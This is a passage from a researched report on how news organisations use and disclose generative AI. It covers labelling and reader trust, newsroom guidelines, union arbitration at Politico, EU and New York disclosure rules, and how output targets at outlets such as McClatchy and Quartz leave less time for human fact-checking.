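| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Articles whose source readers asked to see | 31% | 41% | 46% |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

When the detailed label said that AI had done most of the writing, only 22% would subscribe, even though the label also promised human review. One participant saw no point in paying an outlet that worked this way, saying "then I can just get the news myself".

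The study can't isolate the effect of the promise of review, because the longer label also disclosed more AI use. On lightly edited articles, the one-line label mentioned only an extra layer of editing, while the paragraph-long label mentioned structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. Readers may have reacted to those tasks rather than to the promise. The numbers are also small, and the overall fall in subscriptions from 50% to 28% narrowly missed statistical significance. Fatigue could explain part of the fall, since the session without labels always came first.

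The increase in source-checking looks more encouraging, since a reader who checks the source might catch an error the editor missed. But in interviews, more participants said they spent tokens because the topic interested them (22) than because of trust (19).

When Prajod and colleagues showed participants both kinds of label, 22 of the 34 preferred the detailed one, even though it had been associated with less trust and fewer subscriptions. Toff and Simon found a similar contradiction. In their survey, 81% of people who hadn't seen a label wanted news organisations to alert them to AI use, as did 84% of those who had.

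Readers have had a more mixed response in real newsrooms. Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)* reports a survey that newsrooms invited readers to take at the end of their AI disclosures. Of those who answered, 42% said they were less likely to trust the story after seeing the disclosure, and 30% said more likely. People who often used AI responded more favourably.

In this survey, readers who already distrusted the news were more likely to report losing trust, the reverse of what Toff and Simon found. The methods probably explain the difference. Trusting News asked people how a label had affected them, and someone with almost no trust to lose can still answer "less likely". Toff and Simon compared people who had seen a label with similar people who hadn't, which is better evidence of the label's effect. The Trusting News survey has the advantage of involving outlets that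 readers knew.

### How comfortable readers are with AI

Surveys show that people are less comfortable with news the more AI is used to make it. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 62% of people were comfortable with news made entirely by a human journalist, up four percentage points in a year. Only 43% were comfortable with news made mostly by a person with some help from AI, 21% with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight, and 12% with news made entirely by AI.

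The largest drop, 22 points, is between the two middle options, which both involve a person and a machine but differ in which one leads. A label such as "AI helped" could describe either, so readers who would accept the story if a person led may assume that AI did.

Comfort also depends on the task. More than half of respondents were comfortable with journalists using AI to correct spelling and grammar (55%) or translate (53%). Fewer were comfortable with its use for writing headlines (41%) or rewriting articles for different audiences (30%), and only 19% were comfortable with artificial presenters or authors. People expected news made mostly by AI to be cheaper to produce but less trustworthy. According to the Reuters Institute, they think the benefits will go mainly to publishers.

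These attitudes have changed little. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, adding Australia, Finland and Norway to the original six. *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that across these countries, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI and 19% with news made mostly by AI under some human oversight. The drop from 21% to 19% doesn't show that comfort fell, because the countries differ and in 2025 the Reuters Institute treated two-point gaps as too small to interpret.

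Meanwhile, *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that people's own weekly use of AI in the original six countries rose from 34% in 2025 to 51% in 2026. Of those who used AI for news, 72% trusted its answers. People can ask a chatbot about the news and still want a newspaper to offer something else. Editors who expect readers' discomfort to disappear as they get used to AI have little evidence for this so far.

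### Why silence can pay

An outlet loses some trust as soon as it labels its AI use, and it can avoid that loss by saying nothing, provided no one finds out. Readers ask for disclosure but trust the outlet less when they get it, which *Or they could just not use it?* calls the "paradox of AI disclosure". According to Pew Research Center surveys cited in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, 76% of Americans think it extremely important to know whether AI generated the text they are reading, and 56% would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it.

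An outlet that cares only about its standing will leave AI use unlabelled when the trust it would lose if exposed, multiplied by the chance of exposure, is less than the trust it would lose by labelling the story. Toff and Simon's result suggests that labelling reduces trust by 0.4 points. If exposure reduced trust by ten times as much, or 4 points, the outlet would still lose less trust on average by not labelling whenever the chance of exposure was below 10%.

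That figure is for one story, and the risk grows with each unlabelled story. With a 1% chance of exposure per story, an outlet that publishes 100 unlabelled AI stories has a 63% chance of at least one scandal. The harm from labelling might also build up, or it might fade as readers get used to the labels. The experiments by Toff and Simon and by Prajod and colleagues measured reactions over a few minutes to an hour, with outlets nobody had heard of, so they don't show which is more likely. The size of *E* is also an assumption.

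Most outlets seem to have chosen not to tell readers when they use AI. Disclosure was rare in the audit of American newspapers, and surveys suggest it is rare elsewhere too. In Britain, where more than half of journalists used AI every week in late 2024, only 6% of the public said in 2025 that they saw AI labels daily. Across the six countries, 28% said they saw one at least weekly, although 77% followed the news every day. In the nine-country survey of 2026, 24% said they had seen one in the past week. Some respondents will have overlooked or forgotten labels, as the six excluded participants in the laboratory study did.

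An outlet that doesn't disclose its AI use also affects its competitors. The intern who made TV2's election quiz told Reisjå and Løvlie that trust suffers when "you don't know what is AI and what is not". If she is right, readers who can't tell which stories came from AI may begin to doubt the ones that didn't. An outlet that labels its AI use would then lose trust both because of its own labels and because its rivals don't label theirs.

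In 2025, only about 15% of people said they often or always suspected unlabelled AI in a news story, though most thought they came across it at least some of the time. It is unclear whether labels reduce or increase this suspicion. About a third of people in both Argentina and Japan saw labels daily, but 30% of Argentinians often suspected unlabelled AI, compared with about 10% of people in Japan.

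### How Norwegian newsrooms loosened their labels

In January 2025, NRK, TV2, VG and Dagbladet all had policies requiring clear labels on content created with the help of generative AI. By the September election, labelling had become less consistent, even though journalists were using AI more.

In June, VG changed its rule that AI-generated content "must be labelled clearly". The new rule requires "clear and understandable information about how artificial intelligence is included in journalistic work", which VG can satisfy with a general page about its methods rather than labels on particular stories. During the campaign, VG and Dagbladet linked to such a page at the bottom of every article. NRK and TV2 had public guidelines, but readers had to search for them.

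Dagbladet's AI manager told Reisjå and Løvlie in October 2025 that the paper had dropped all its labels about six months earlier because AI was now part of so many steps in the writing process. He added that readers probably expect it in most cases. The 2025 survey, which didn't include Norway, partly supports this, since 51% of respondents thought news media used AI always or often. But a general belief that newsrooms use AI doesn't help anyone judge a particular story, and few people regularly suspected that a story they were reading had been made with AI.

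VG's AI manager compared AI with Microsoft Excel. He said newspapers don't tell readers when they have used a spreadsheet, and that journalists have to be critical of their sources whatever software they use. A Dagbladet journalist similarly compared AI with Google and the telephone.

The comparison with Excel works for some uses. A reporter who uses AI to find the budget paper and then reads it has used a search tool, and readers lose nothing if they aren't told. But unlike Excel, AI can also choose the words of a story. Dagbladet also had a tool that could turn a story from another outlet, such as the Daily Mail, into a draft within seconds. A reporter would then "fix it a bit" and publish it, the AI manager said, and the results were often among the day's most-read stories. Readers would reasonably assume that a journalist had written them.

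None of the four election quizzes carried an AI label. TV2's intern thought she could have been more open about using AI, but said it had not influenced the result, because she had used the tools as "a kind of complicated search engine". Dagbladet's quiz maker said he didn't know how AI had affected his quiz. Neither could have written a precise label, since a journalist has to notice the software's influence before disclosing it.

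The managers attributed the changes to the spread of AI through their work. Reisjå and Løvlie suspect that fear of losing readers' trust also played a part. At the start of the year, NRK's manager had said that people became sceptical when they learned AI was involved, and that new AI content might not be worth having if it reduced trust in the broadcaster. This lends the suspicion some support, although the managers at VG and Dagbladet did not say it themselves.

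### What deserves a label

Legal duties aside, a newsroom could label every use of AI, only the uses that shape a story's content, or none.

Labelling every use of AI takes the decision to disclose away from people with a reason to keep quiet, and it is close to what most readers say they want. But a newsroom that transcribes its interviews with AI would have to label almost every story, and the library report would carry the same notice whether AI had transcribed the meeting or written the article. Readers would soon stop looking at the labels. Six of the people Prajod and colleagues interviewed expected readers to skip long disclosures, and some compared them with the cookie notices that people accept unread. The newsroom would also lose trust over uses that most readers don't mind.

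The argument for labelling nothing is that the editor is responsible for the whole story, however the reporter produced it. A label can weaken that responsibility. In spring 2025, VG launched a general chatbot called HeiVG and presented it as a "non-editorial service", which signalled that the paper couldn't fully vouch for its answers. On a news story, a similar notice could become an excuse for errors. Some readers are content to leave this to the editor. In Toff and Simon's survey, 15% of respondents who hadn't seen a label, and 11% of those who had seen one, said they didn't need to know how an outlet used AI as long as it stood by its reporting.

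That position requires readers to trust checks they can't see, and only a third of people believe that journalists regularly make them. It suits an outlet with a strong reputation, whose readers will give it the benefit of the doubt. But a careless outlet can say the same thing, and readers can't tell the two apart until the careless one publishes an error that someone notices.

Labelling only AI drafts and AI judgements fits readers' opinions best, since they are much more comfortable with AI as a proofreader than as an author. It would also keep labels rare enough to be informative. However, it is hard to decide what counts as an AI judgement. A reporter who takes the angle of the library story from a chatbot but writes every word may see nothing to disclose, even though the chatbot's suggestion determined what the story is about. Newsrooms could reduce the problem by listing specific uses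 in advance, such as drafting, summarising and choosing an angle, instead of asking each reporter whether AI made a judgement.

This narrower rule seems the best of the three, provided the label also describes the checks. Readers in the Trusting News survey wanted to know how and why the newsroom had used AI and what people had done to oversee it. Many participants in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, including 8 of the 11 who preferred the single line, suggested a short notice that readers could open for more detail. The study didn't test that design, so its effect on trust is unknown.

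For the library story, the notice might read: "AI drafted this report from a recording. Our reporter confirmed the vote with the clerk." A paper that hadn't called the clerk could print the same notice, but the clerk could expose the lie. An editor who has to approve the notice also has a reason to ask, before the story runs, whether anyone made the call.

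## Guidelines, union contracts and laws behind the norms

A paper that prints such notices out of habit can stop as soon as a new editor dislikes them. A written rule is harder to drop quietly, but its effect depends on who can enforce it. Managers enforce newsroom guidelines against their staff but have little reason to enforce them against themselves. A union can enforce a contract against the managers, and a regulator or court can enforce a law against the company.

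### What guidelines tell a reporter

De Lima-Santos and colleagues analysed AI guidelines from media organisations in 17 countries and found that almost all required human supervision. But newsrooms that agree on this principle can still give reporters very different instructions.

The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, bans the use of generative AI to produce content "in all circumstances" and warns staff that editors can fire them for using it. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* quotes this policy alongside one that allows AI-assisted stories if journalists verify the output and tell readers about the AI and its limitations. The BBC's guidelines fall between these two. According to the Reuters Institute, they are more open to AI that gives journalists information or analysis than to AI that creates content for publication.

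Each policy leaves a different gap. The ban doesn't make clear whether reporters may ask a chatbot for an angle if they write every word themselves. The permissive policy depends on what counts as verifying. Under the BBC's distinction, reporters may use AI to help them understand a council paper but may not paste even one sentence of its explanation into the story, a mistake that is easy to make without noticing.

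Outside contributors need their own rules because editors can't fire them. Crikey enforced its AI ban against a contributor who had never received the guidelines. The Wall Street Journal lets opinion contributors use AI without telling readers. A newsroom could make sure contributors know its AI rules by putting them in the commissioning email and asking contributors to accept them before they start writing.

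### Newsrooms without a policy

Many journalists work without even a vague rule on AI. In the Reuters Institute's British survey from late 2024, 60% of journalists said their main outlet had a guideline on at least one of the AI issues the researchers listed. Only 44% reported one on human oversight and control, and 27% one on bias and fairness. Some of the journalists who reported no guidelines may have worked for outlets that had them, but guidelines they hadn't heard of couldn't have influenced their work. Only 32% said their outlet offered any training in AI.

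Written policies seem to be rarer in the United States. The audit of American newspapers looked for public AI policies at 200 outlets and found none at 186. Twelve of the others allowed AI and two prohibited it. Some of the 186 may have internal policies, which would guide staff, but readers could not hold an outlet to a policy they haven't seen. The audit started from articles that an AI detector had flagged, so these outlets had probably published AI text and may not represent American newspapers in general.

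For *Journalism in the AI era*, Radcliffe (2025) surveyed 221 journalists in more than 70 countries across the Global South and emerging economies in late 2024. Of these, 81.7% used AI in their work, but only 13% reported an official AI policy at their workplace. Most of the AI users (57.6%) had taught themselves. All the respondents had attended Thomson Reuters Foundation training programmes and chose to answer a survey about AI, so they may use it more than their colleagues.

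Overwork is one reason newsrooms lack AI policies. Pitluk, Wilson and Inman interviewed 15 editors at leading American magazines for a 2025 study, which the website Editing Research summarises. Most of the magazines had no formal AI policy, and editors said they were too understaffed and overworked to write a comprehensive one. The magazines left decisions about AI to individual writers and editors. Lack of time therefore hinders both writing a policy and carrying out the review it is meant to ensure.

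### Approval at a glance

The most common written safeguard is a rule that a person must check and approve AI-generated material before publication. A publishing system can record the approval, which takes one click, but the checking takes much longer and may leave no record. An editor who has ten minutes to publish twenty AI summaries can still approve them all, and someone who looks at the records later can't tell those approvals from ones that followed an hour of work.

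This makes the rule more useful for assigning blame than for preventing errors. After the Sacramento Bee's error about a congressman's accusers, McClatchy could point to the reporters' approval, but the approval didn't show which materials they had compared.

Newsrooms can make the rule testable by asking journalists for something they can easily supply only after doing the check. For the library story, they might ask for the following:

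| Usual wording | Testable version | What an editor could then find out |
|---|---|---|
| A person must review AI text | The story file names the checker and lists the facts they confirmed | Whether anyone called the clerk about the vote |
| Quotations must be accurate | Each quotation carries a time in the recording or a link to a document | Whether the council member said those words |
| Journalists remain responsible for AI output | A log records which tool the reporter used and for what | Whether the reason for the delay came from the reporter or the chatbot |

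The second rule could have stopped The New York Times from printing the false Poilievre quotation, because the reporter would have had no speech to link to. It also adds little work for reporters who have just checked a quotation against the recording, since the timestamp is already on their screen. A reporter who skipped the check would have to do it then or make up an entry.

A reporter could still falsify the log, but an editor can test it by checking a sample of entries. If one entry in ten is false, an editor who checks 20 random entries against their sources has an 88% chance of finding at least one false entry (1 − 0.9²⁰). The editor can't test approvals this way, because an approval contains no claim to compare with a source.

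A log doesn't show what a story leaves out, such as the roof in the library story, and a newsroom that treats a complete log as proof of a good story may check for omissions less often.

Management can also change a guideline whenever it likes, as VG did when it loosened its labelling rule before the Norwegian election. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, complained to the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms don't have to follow their own guidelines and "can change them at will". The Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) describes his support for a new state law. His union has also been writing AI rules into contracts, which management can't change alone.

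### Notice clauses

In a unionised American newsroom, the union and the company sign a collective bargaining agreement that covers pay and working conditions. If the union believes the company has broken the agreement, it files a grievance. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, they can take it to an arbitrator, an outsider whose decision binds both.

Many NewsGuild contracts require the company to give notice, normally 30 days, before introducing new technology. Mills Rodrigo reports that unions at the Sacramento Bee, the Idaho Statesman and McClatchy's four Washington papers filed grievances over the Content Scaling Agent. The Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall* adds the Miami Herald and the Kansas City Star, bringing the total to at least eight papers. There seems to be no published ruling on these grievances yet.

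Thirty days' notice is enough time to try the tool on old stories, count its mistakes and decide who will review the results. None of this could happen in advance at the Bee, where reporters weren't expecting the tool. But a notice clause doesn't let the union reject the tool, so a company can wait thirty days and then introduce it unchanged.

Unions have therefore tried to regulate how companies use AI as well as when they introduce it. The Pacific Northwest Newspaper Guild in Washington state has been negotiating with McClatchy since mid-2025, and CJR reports that nobody in the talks has pushed for a complete ban. The guild's proposals include clear labels, human review and a ban on impersonating journalists, according to The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI. Their Union Is Pushing Back*. Union members at the investigative newsroom ProPublica held a one-day strike in April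 2026, partly over how the organisation would use AI with their work, according to CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026).

The AI clauses in union contracts vary in what they protect. According to Nieman Lab, a 2024 contract at the digital publisher Ziff Davis doesn't limit particular uses of AI but requires editorial review by people "with editing responsibilities". The company therefore can't leave the review to the engineers who built the tool, though a cursory review by an editor would still comply.

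The Seattle Times has agreed that AI won't interview sources or write stories. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI*, reports that the union wanted the same protection for other jobs, including copy editors. Leaving out copy editors matters for accuracy because a paper could have humans write every story and still remove the people most likely to notice a wrong name or sum.

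Written rules can also push journalists towards AI. McClatchy ordered its Washington and Idaho reporters to use the Content Scaling Agent at least once a week and threatened those who refuse with a verbal warning, according to a Poynter report relayed by Buchanan. The unions say the order breaches their contracts. The company now decides whether these reporters use AI, a choice their professional identity used to govern.

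### The Politico arbitration

The strongest test so far of an AI clause in a union contract comes from Politico, an American political news outlet. The union's first contract, ratified in 2024, requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. The contract also requires AI used in newsgathering to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) describes how the company introduced two AI products without the required notice.

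Politico's Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and vice-presidential debate at the top of the homepage. Nobody edited the summaries, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected. Its Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited articles by Politico's journalists. No editor reviewed these either, so reporters' names could appear as support for claims they had never made.

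Politico argued at the hearing that its editorial standards didn't apply to such experiments. Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, admitted that he wouldn't publish some of the Report-Builder's faulty output as articles. But he argued that the tool sat "outside the newsroom" because product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff didn't review its output, according to Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*. Although subscribers would still see Politico's name on a report, this reasoning would let a company escape the duty to have editors check AI text by not giving it to editors.

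The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. He found that Politico had broken the requirements for notice and human oversight. In his view, AI is the better choice if speed matters more than accuracy, but AI as Politico had used it could not yet match people's accuracy and reliability.

That comparison concerns products from 2024, and AI has improved a great deal since. A company with a better tool might persuade another arbitrator that the tool's output met the newsroom's standards. A better tool would be less likely to change the other findings, because the contract required notice and human oversight however accurate the tool was.

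Most of the published detail comes from the union, which had just won. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) reports that Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief told staff they respected the decision but said the company had to adapt quickly. In May 2026, the company agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026).

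Because Politico's ethical standards were part of the contract, an outsider judged the complaint about unedited summaries. If the standards had been only a guideline, journalists could still have complained, but management would have judged the complaint. Enforcement was slow, however. It took about 21 months from the union's first grievances in August 2024 to get rid of both tools, long after people had read the convention coverage.

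An arbitrator's ruling also binds only the parties to the contract. Other unions can cite the Politico case when they bargain, but it gives no rights to journalists without a union, such as those at 13 of McClatchy's 30 papers.

### Press councils and the European exemption

Press councils cover newsrooms with or without unions. Most are self-regulatory, so their rulings are stronger than guidelines but weaker than laws. The German Press Council, for example, can publicly reprimand a newspaper but can't fine it. Readers who complain at least get a decision from someone outside the paper.

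Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires publishers to label AI-generated or AI-manipulated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label* (2026) puts the possible penalty at 3% of turnover. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Publishers can use professional standards to help show that they qualify for this exemption.

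In guidelines issued that July, the European Commission (2026) says that review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text deliberately, and at least to check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor actually uses their authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checks, automated reviews, cursory approvals and the mere existence of an editorial policy don't qualify. The publisher should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

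This is much more demanding than the usual rule requiring human approval. In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper's website carries an AI summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision. The paper can publish the summary without a label if an editor checks it against the original article, but not if the editor only glances at it. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, so approval of one version doesn't cover substantively different versions that AI tools produce from it.

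The exemption gives outlets a reason to review AI-written text, because labels seem to reduce readers' trust somewhat and an outlet that does the review can legally omit them. The absence of a label should mean either that AI didn't write the text or that someone checked it. But readers who want to know about all AI drafting will learn less than they would like, and a careless outlet can omit the label by falsely claiming a review.

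A regulator would need evidence from inside the newsroom to test such a claim. The law firm William Fry advises in *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* that organisations will need documented editorial workflows that name who is responsible. A log with a named checker and a source for each quotation would provide much of that evidence, far more than an approval click alone.

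It is uncertain how strictly regulators will apply the standard. The Commission also lets media companies rely on their existing editorial processes, many of which require a human approval that an editor can give in seconds. The guidelines suggest that such a quick approval isn't enough, but they are an interpretation of the law, and the courts have the final say.

### New York's bill

New York's legislature passed the FAIR News Act in June 2026. As introduced, the bill required an employee with editorial control to review AI-created news before publication, according to the New York State Senate. It would also have made companies tell their journalists how and when they used AI. The legislature removed both requirements before passing the bill, which now covers only labelling. Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it.

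The bill requires a label on news that AI has "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". The Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act Heads to Hochul for Signature* (2026) notes an exception for content eligible for copyright registration. American copyright protects only human authorship, so the exception depends on how much a person contributed to the text. The European exemption depends on whether a person checked the text, so an AI draft that an editor checked but barely changed could qualify for it but not for the bill's exception.

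| What happens to the AI draft | European rule | New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| An editor checks every fact and changes a few words | No label, if the publisher takes responsibility | Probably a label |
| A reporter rewrites much of it for style and checks nothing | Label | Perhaps no label |
| An editor glances at it and approves it | Label | Label |

The New York answers are less certain because a court would have to decide how much rewriting is enough. Publishers that want to avoid a label still have a reason to rewrite drafts under the New York bill and to check them under the European rule. Only checking reduces over-reliance, because a rewritten claim can still be false.

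Hilke Schellman, who teaches journalism at New York University, doubts that newsrooms could apply the bill's wording even in good faith. She told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that the bill doesn't make clear whether using AI to polish grammar is acceptable or whether using it for research would require a label.

### Press freedom

Vague wording is more dangerous if the government decides what it means. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal group that supports journalists, argues that the New York bill would force news organisations to print the government's preferred message about one technology. Courts could fine an outlet and order it to stop publishing unlabelled material. Rottman fears that officials would use this power to skew public debate. FIRE, a free-speech group, points out that the state attorney general would help enforce the law against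 newsrooms that report on the attorney general.

Supporters reply that no one will enforce the rules if the matter is left to newsrooms. Schleuss says the law would hold newsrooms to promises they already make. Susan DeCarava, president of the NewsGuild of New York, called it a "first legislative step" towards making media companies accountable for their use of AI, according to TheWrap's *New York Passes Legislation Requiring AI Disclosures in News Content*. A label also leaves the outlet free to publish anything about the council, including things the council would prefer to keep quiet.

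That reply answers part of the objection, because a fixed label on a clearly defined kind of text gives officials little room to favour one opinion over another. But "substantially" is vague, so an official who disliked a story could use a dispute over its label to seek an order against it. Narrower wording and fines instead of court orders would reduce this danger, though they wouldn't satisfy people who object to any compulsory label.

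The European rule risks exposing confidential sources, because a regulator judging whether an editor's review was substantive may want to see drafts, notes and messages that can identify them. The Commission is willing to accept existing editorial standards, which makes such requests less likely but also makes it easier for an outlet to avoid the label without a proper review.

Rottman accepts AI rules in principle but prefers to set them through union contracts, which he would protect from state interference. The Politico case gives his view some support, because an arbitrator enforced the outlet's own standards and no government official decided how it should cover politics. But contracts can't help the many newsrooms without a union.

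Hochul may share some of the free-speech concerns. On 20 November 2026, she vetoed a separate bill requiring AI platforms to warn users about possible inaccuracies, saying that its "one-size-fits-all approach" might raise constitutional problems (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). She objected mainly that the warning would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual. That objection doesn't apply to the FAIR News Act, which covers only news, but American courts give editorial decisions some of their strongest protection.

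## What faster production and smaller staffs do to the checks

A law or a contract can require an editor to check an AI draft, but the editor still needs the time to do it and enough knowledge to notice what is wrong. Newsrooms were short of both long before generative AI. By 2008, a team at Cardiff University led by Justin Lewis had found that 80% of stories in Britain's quality press were not original, and that reporters had generated only 12%. The BBC journalist Waseem Zakir used the word "churnalism" for the practice of processing copy from a news agency or press office and perhaps adding a local quote.

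Peter Preston, a former editor of The Guardian, thought the alarm was overdone because journalists had never been free of such pressure. But AI gives reporters more to check. A reporter who reprints a press release knows who wrote it and can ring the press officer. If a chatbot rewrites the release first, the reporter has to check the chatbot's changes as well as the company's claims.

### Nine minutes an article

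On 8 October 2026, the business site Quartz published at least 52 articles under the byline of one reporter, Cris Tolomia, who seems to rely heavily on AI. Waugh estimates the reporter's output at about 20,000 words a day. In an eight-hour day, a reporter publishing 52 articles would have about nine minutes for each one to choose a subject, find a source, prompt the software, and read, check and publish the result. Even working 24 hours without a break would allow less than 28 minutes per article.

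Most of the site's articles are rewrites from other sources, so the reporter doesn't have to arrange interviews. A fast worker might just have time to compare a 400-word rewrite with its source, but not to check whether the source was right as well. The subjects range from dog breeds to cybersecurity and AI drug research, and hardly anyone knows enough about all of them to notice a plausible mistake.

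Lijo's model of review gives a rough idea of the shortfall. In his example, a reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft with a 10% chance of error, so 52 drafts would take more than ten hours. With a better tool that makes errors in 2% of drafts, checking them would take about three and a half hours. That would fit into the day only if everything else took no more than five minutes per article. Both calculations assume that the reporter works alone, but colleagues may share the checking.

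The reporter's page has no photograph, biography or email address, so a reader who spots an error can't easily contact the person named in the byline. Quartz seems to put more human effort into other products, such as its newsletters, which appear to contain original journalism, and a recently launched six-part investigative podcast. This makes commercial sense when Google and social media send fewer readers to websites, but the quick rewrites are still published under the Quartz name.

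Writing a lot with AI doesn't always rule out careful checking. An editor at Fortune magazine used AI to produce more than 600 articles in eight months, or between three and four per working day, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. If the editor had no other duties, that left more than two hours for each article, which is enough time to call someone to check a fact.

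AI's effect on checking depends on how a newsroom uses the time saved. In an invented example, a reporter spends 90 minutes reporting and writing each story and 30 minutes checking it, which allows four stories in eight hours. AI then cuts the reporting and writing time to 45 minutes per story.

| What the newsroom does | Stories per reporter per day | Checking time per story |
|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 4 | 30 minutes |
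| Uses AI and keeps the same output | 4 | up to 75 minutes |
| Uses AI and publishes half as much again | 6 | 35 minutes |
| Uses AI and doubles its output | 8 | 15 minutes |
| Uses AI, keeps its total output and lays off half its reporters | 8 | 15 minutes |

In this example, moderate growth in output leaves enough time for the checks. Doubling output or halving staff cuts the time per story in half, although the software is equally good in every row that uses it.

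### Production targets in Norway

Dagbladet's AI manager called its tool for rewriting other outlets' articles a "quotation story machine". He told Reisjå and Løvlie that some people wrote three such stories in an evening while also doing "actually important journalistic work". Reporters had clear instructions to know the story they put into the tool and to review all its output carefully.

A reporter who follows those instructions will catch changes the tool has made to the original, but not errors the Daily Mail made, which the tool lets reporters repeat with almost no effort. The manager's distinction between these stories and important work may also encourage reporters to hurry, even though many people read the rewrites.

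VG regularly measured how many of its journalists were using AI at the same time, with a goal of 80%. The figure reached a record 60% during the election campaign. This measure doesn't distinguish between a journalist who verifies every sentence and one who pastes the answer into a story. The target also gives journalists a reason to use AI for tasks it does badly.

VG requires journalists to run new ideas through an AI service before talking to a colleague. The rule may spare colleagues many weak ideas, so it isn't obviously bad for the journalism, but it can also weaken an early check. A colleague who hears a rough idea may point out that a source is unreliable or that the real story lies elsewhere. If the idea arrives with an AI-suggested angle, the colleague is more likely to discuss that angle than to assess the idea independently.

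VG's manager believed the company had to explore AI to avoid being "shot or eaten by anyone else". Such fear can make errors seem acceptable. The managers at VG and Dagbladet said their organisations needed to tolerate more mistakes caused by AI, whereas TV2's manager said two or three errors in every story would not be okay. TV2 has public broadcasting duties, which may explain its lower tolerance.

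### McClatchy's Content Scaling Agent

McClatchy built its Content Scaling Agent on Claude, Anthropic's language model. A journalist gives the tool links to one or more published stories, selects up to five target audiences and chooses a length between 200 and 1,500 words. The tool then drafts a new version in the paper's style. It can also produce a video script, a bullet-point summary or an explainer with phrases chosen to do well on Google, according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. In April 2026, for example, the Miami Herald published a story of nearly 1,100 words about a supermarket chain's customer weighing scales, followed eight days later by a 212-word bullet-point version.

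Management argues that the tool does the mechanical work of adapting a story and leaves journalists free for judgement and storytelling. Eric Nelson, the company's vice president of local news, told staff that choosing an audience could reveal angles a reporter had missed, and that some AI versions had done better than the originals. The tool is also less risky than one that drafts from a raw transcript, because a reviewer can compare its text with a finished article that an editor has already read.

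But Nelson also told the staff, "we need more stories and we need more inventory". In publishing, inventory means space to sell to advertisers. A tool that produces more versions of a story saves time only if journalists would otherwise have written those versions by hand. CJR reported that McClatchy's labour negotiator told the Sacramento Bee's union that the tool would let journalists report instead of "manually creating alternate versions of content". If journalists rarely wrote such versions before, the tool saves them little time and gives them more text to check.

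Several McClatchy journalists said they had to check and correct the AI's output on top of their existing work, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. Ariane Lange of the Sacramento Bee had warned in the spring that the tool might overburden editors too. Its evening roundups mixed up the days of the week, an error that a quick check could have caught.

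Editors also need time to decide whether an accurate text is worth publishing. A reporter at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania wrote that a military museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. For the Memorial Day weekend, when people search for things to do, the AI tool rewrote this as a story saying the museum was still closed. The story could have passed a fact-check, but it told readers almost nothing new.

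The tool did attract readers, writing four of McClatchy's five top articles in April. Meanwhile, the company's revenue was down $34 million from the year before, and its sites were getting fewer than 4 million new known users a month, down from 15 million a year earlier. Executives had an understandable reason to want more of what people clicked on, although clicks don't measure accuracy.

McClatchy has made AI use part of job descriptions and performance reviews. According to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*, Nelson told staff that "defiant" journalists would fall behind, and executives at a later meeting warned reluctant journalists to embrace AI-written articles or see their jobs disappear. Such warnings work against professional identity, since a reporter who refuses to hand the writing to AI now risks looking like a poor employee.

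Faster production and smaller staffs also weaken the effect of reputation. The reporter in the earlier calculation saved time worth $8,000 a year by skipping checks but ran a 33% risk of losing $100,000, so it was better to check. Suppose that checking every story now makes the reporter miss an output target, which raises the risk of being laid off and losing the same $100,000. If that risk rises by more than 25 percentage points, even a reporter with a career at stake does better by skipping the checks.

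McClatchy also tried to reduce its formal duty to review AI text. In talks with the Pacific Northwest guild, it crossed out a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review for any generative AI content. It proposed limiting the duty to content that AI had "substantially" created, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026). By April, the two sides had tentatively agreed to require human involvement when AI content relied substantially on a reporter's work.

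### The September layoffs

On 10 September 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and other media workers at 17 publications. Noveck (2026), in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*, puts this at about 30% of the company's NewsGuild members, while The NewsGuild-CWA (2026), in *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers*, puts it at about 40%. The count excludes editors and any cuts at the 13 papers without a union.

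Mills Rodrigo reports that the Idaho Statesman lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, leaving a staff of nine. Luchetta and Oppie (2026) give the same layoff figures in *McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom*. The paper went from one editor for every four or five reporters to one for eight.

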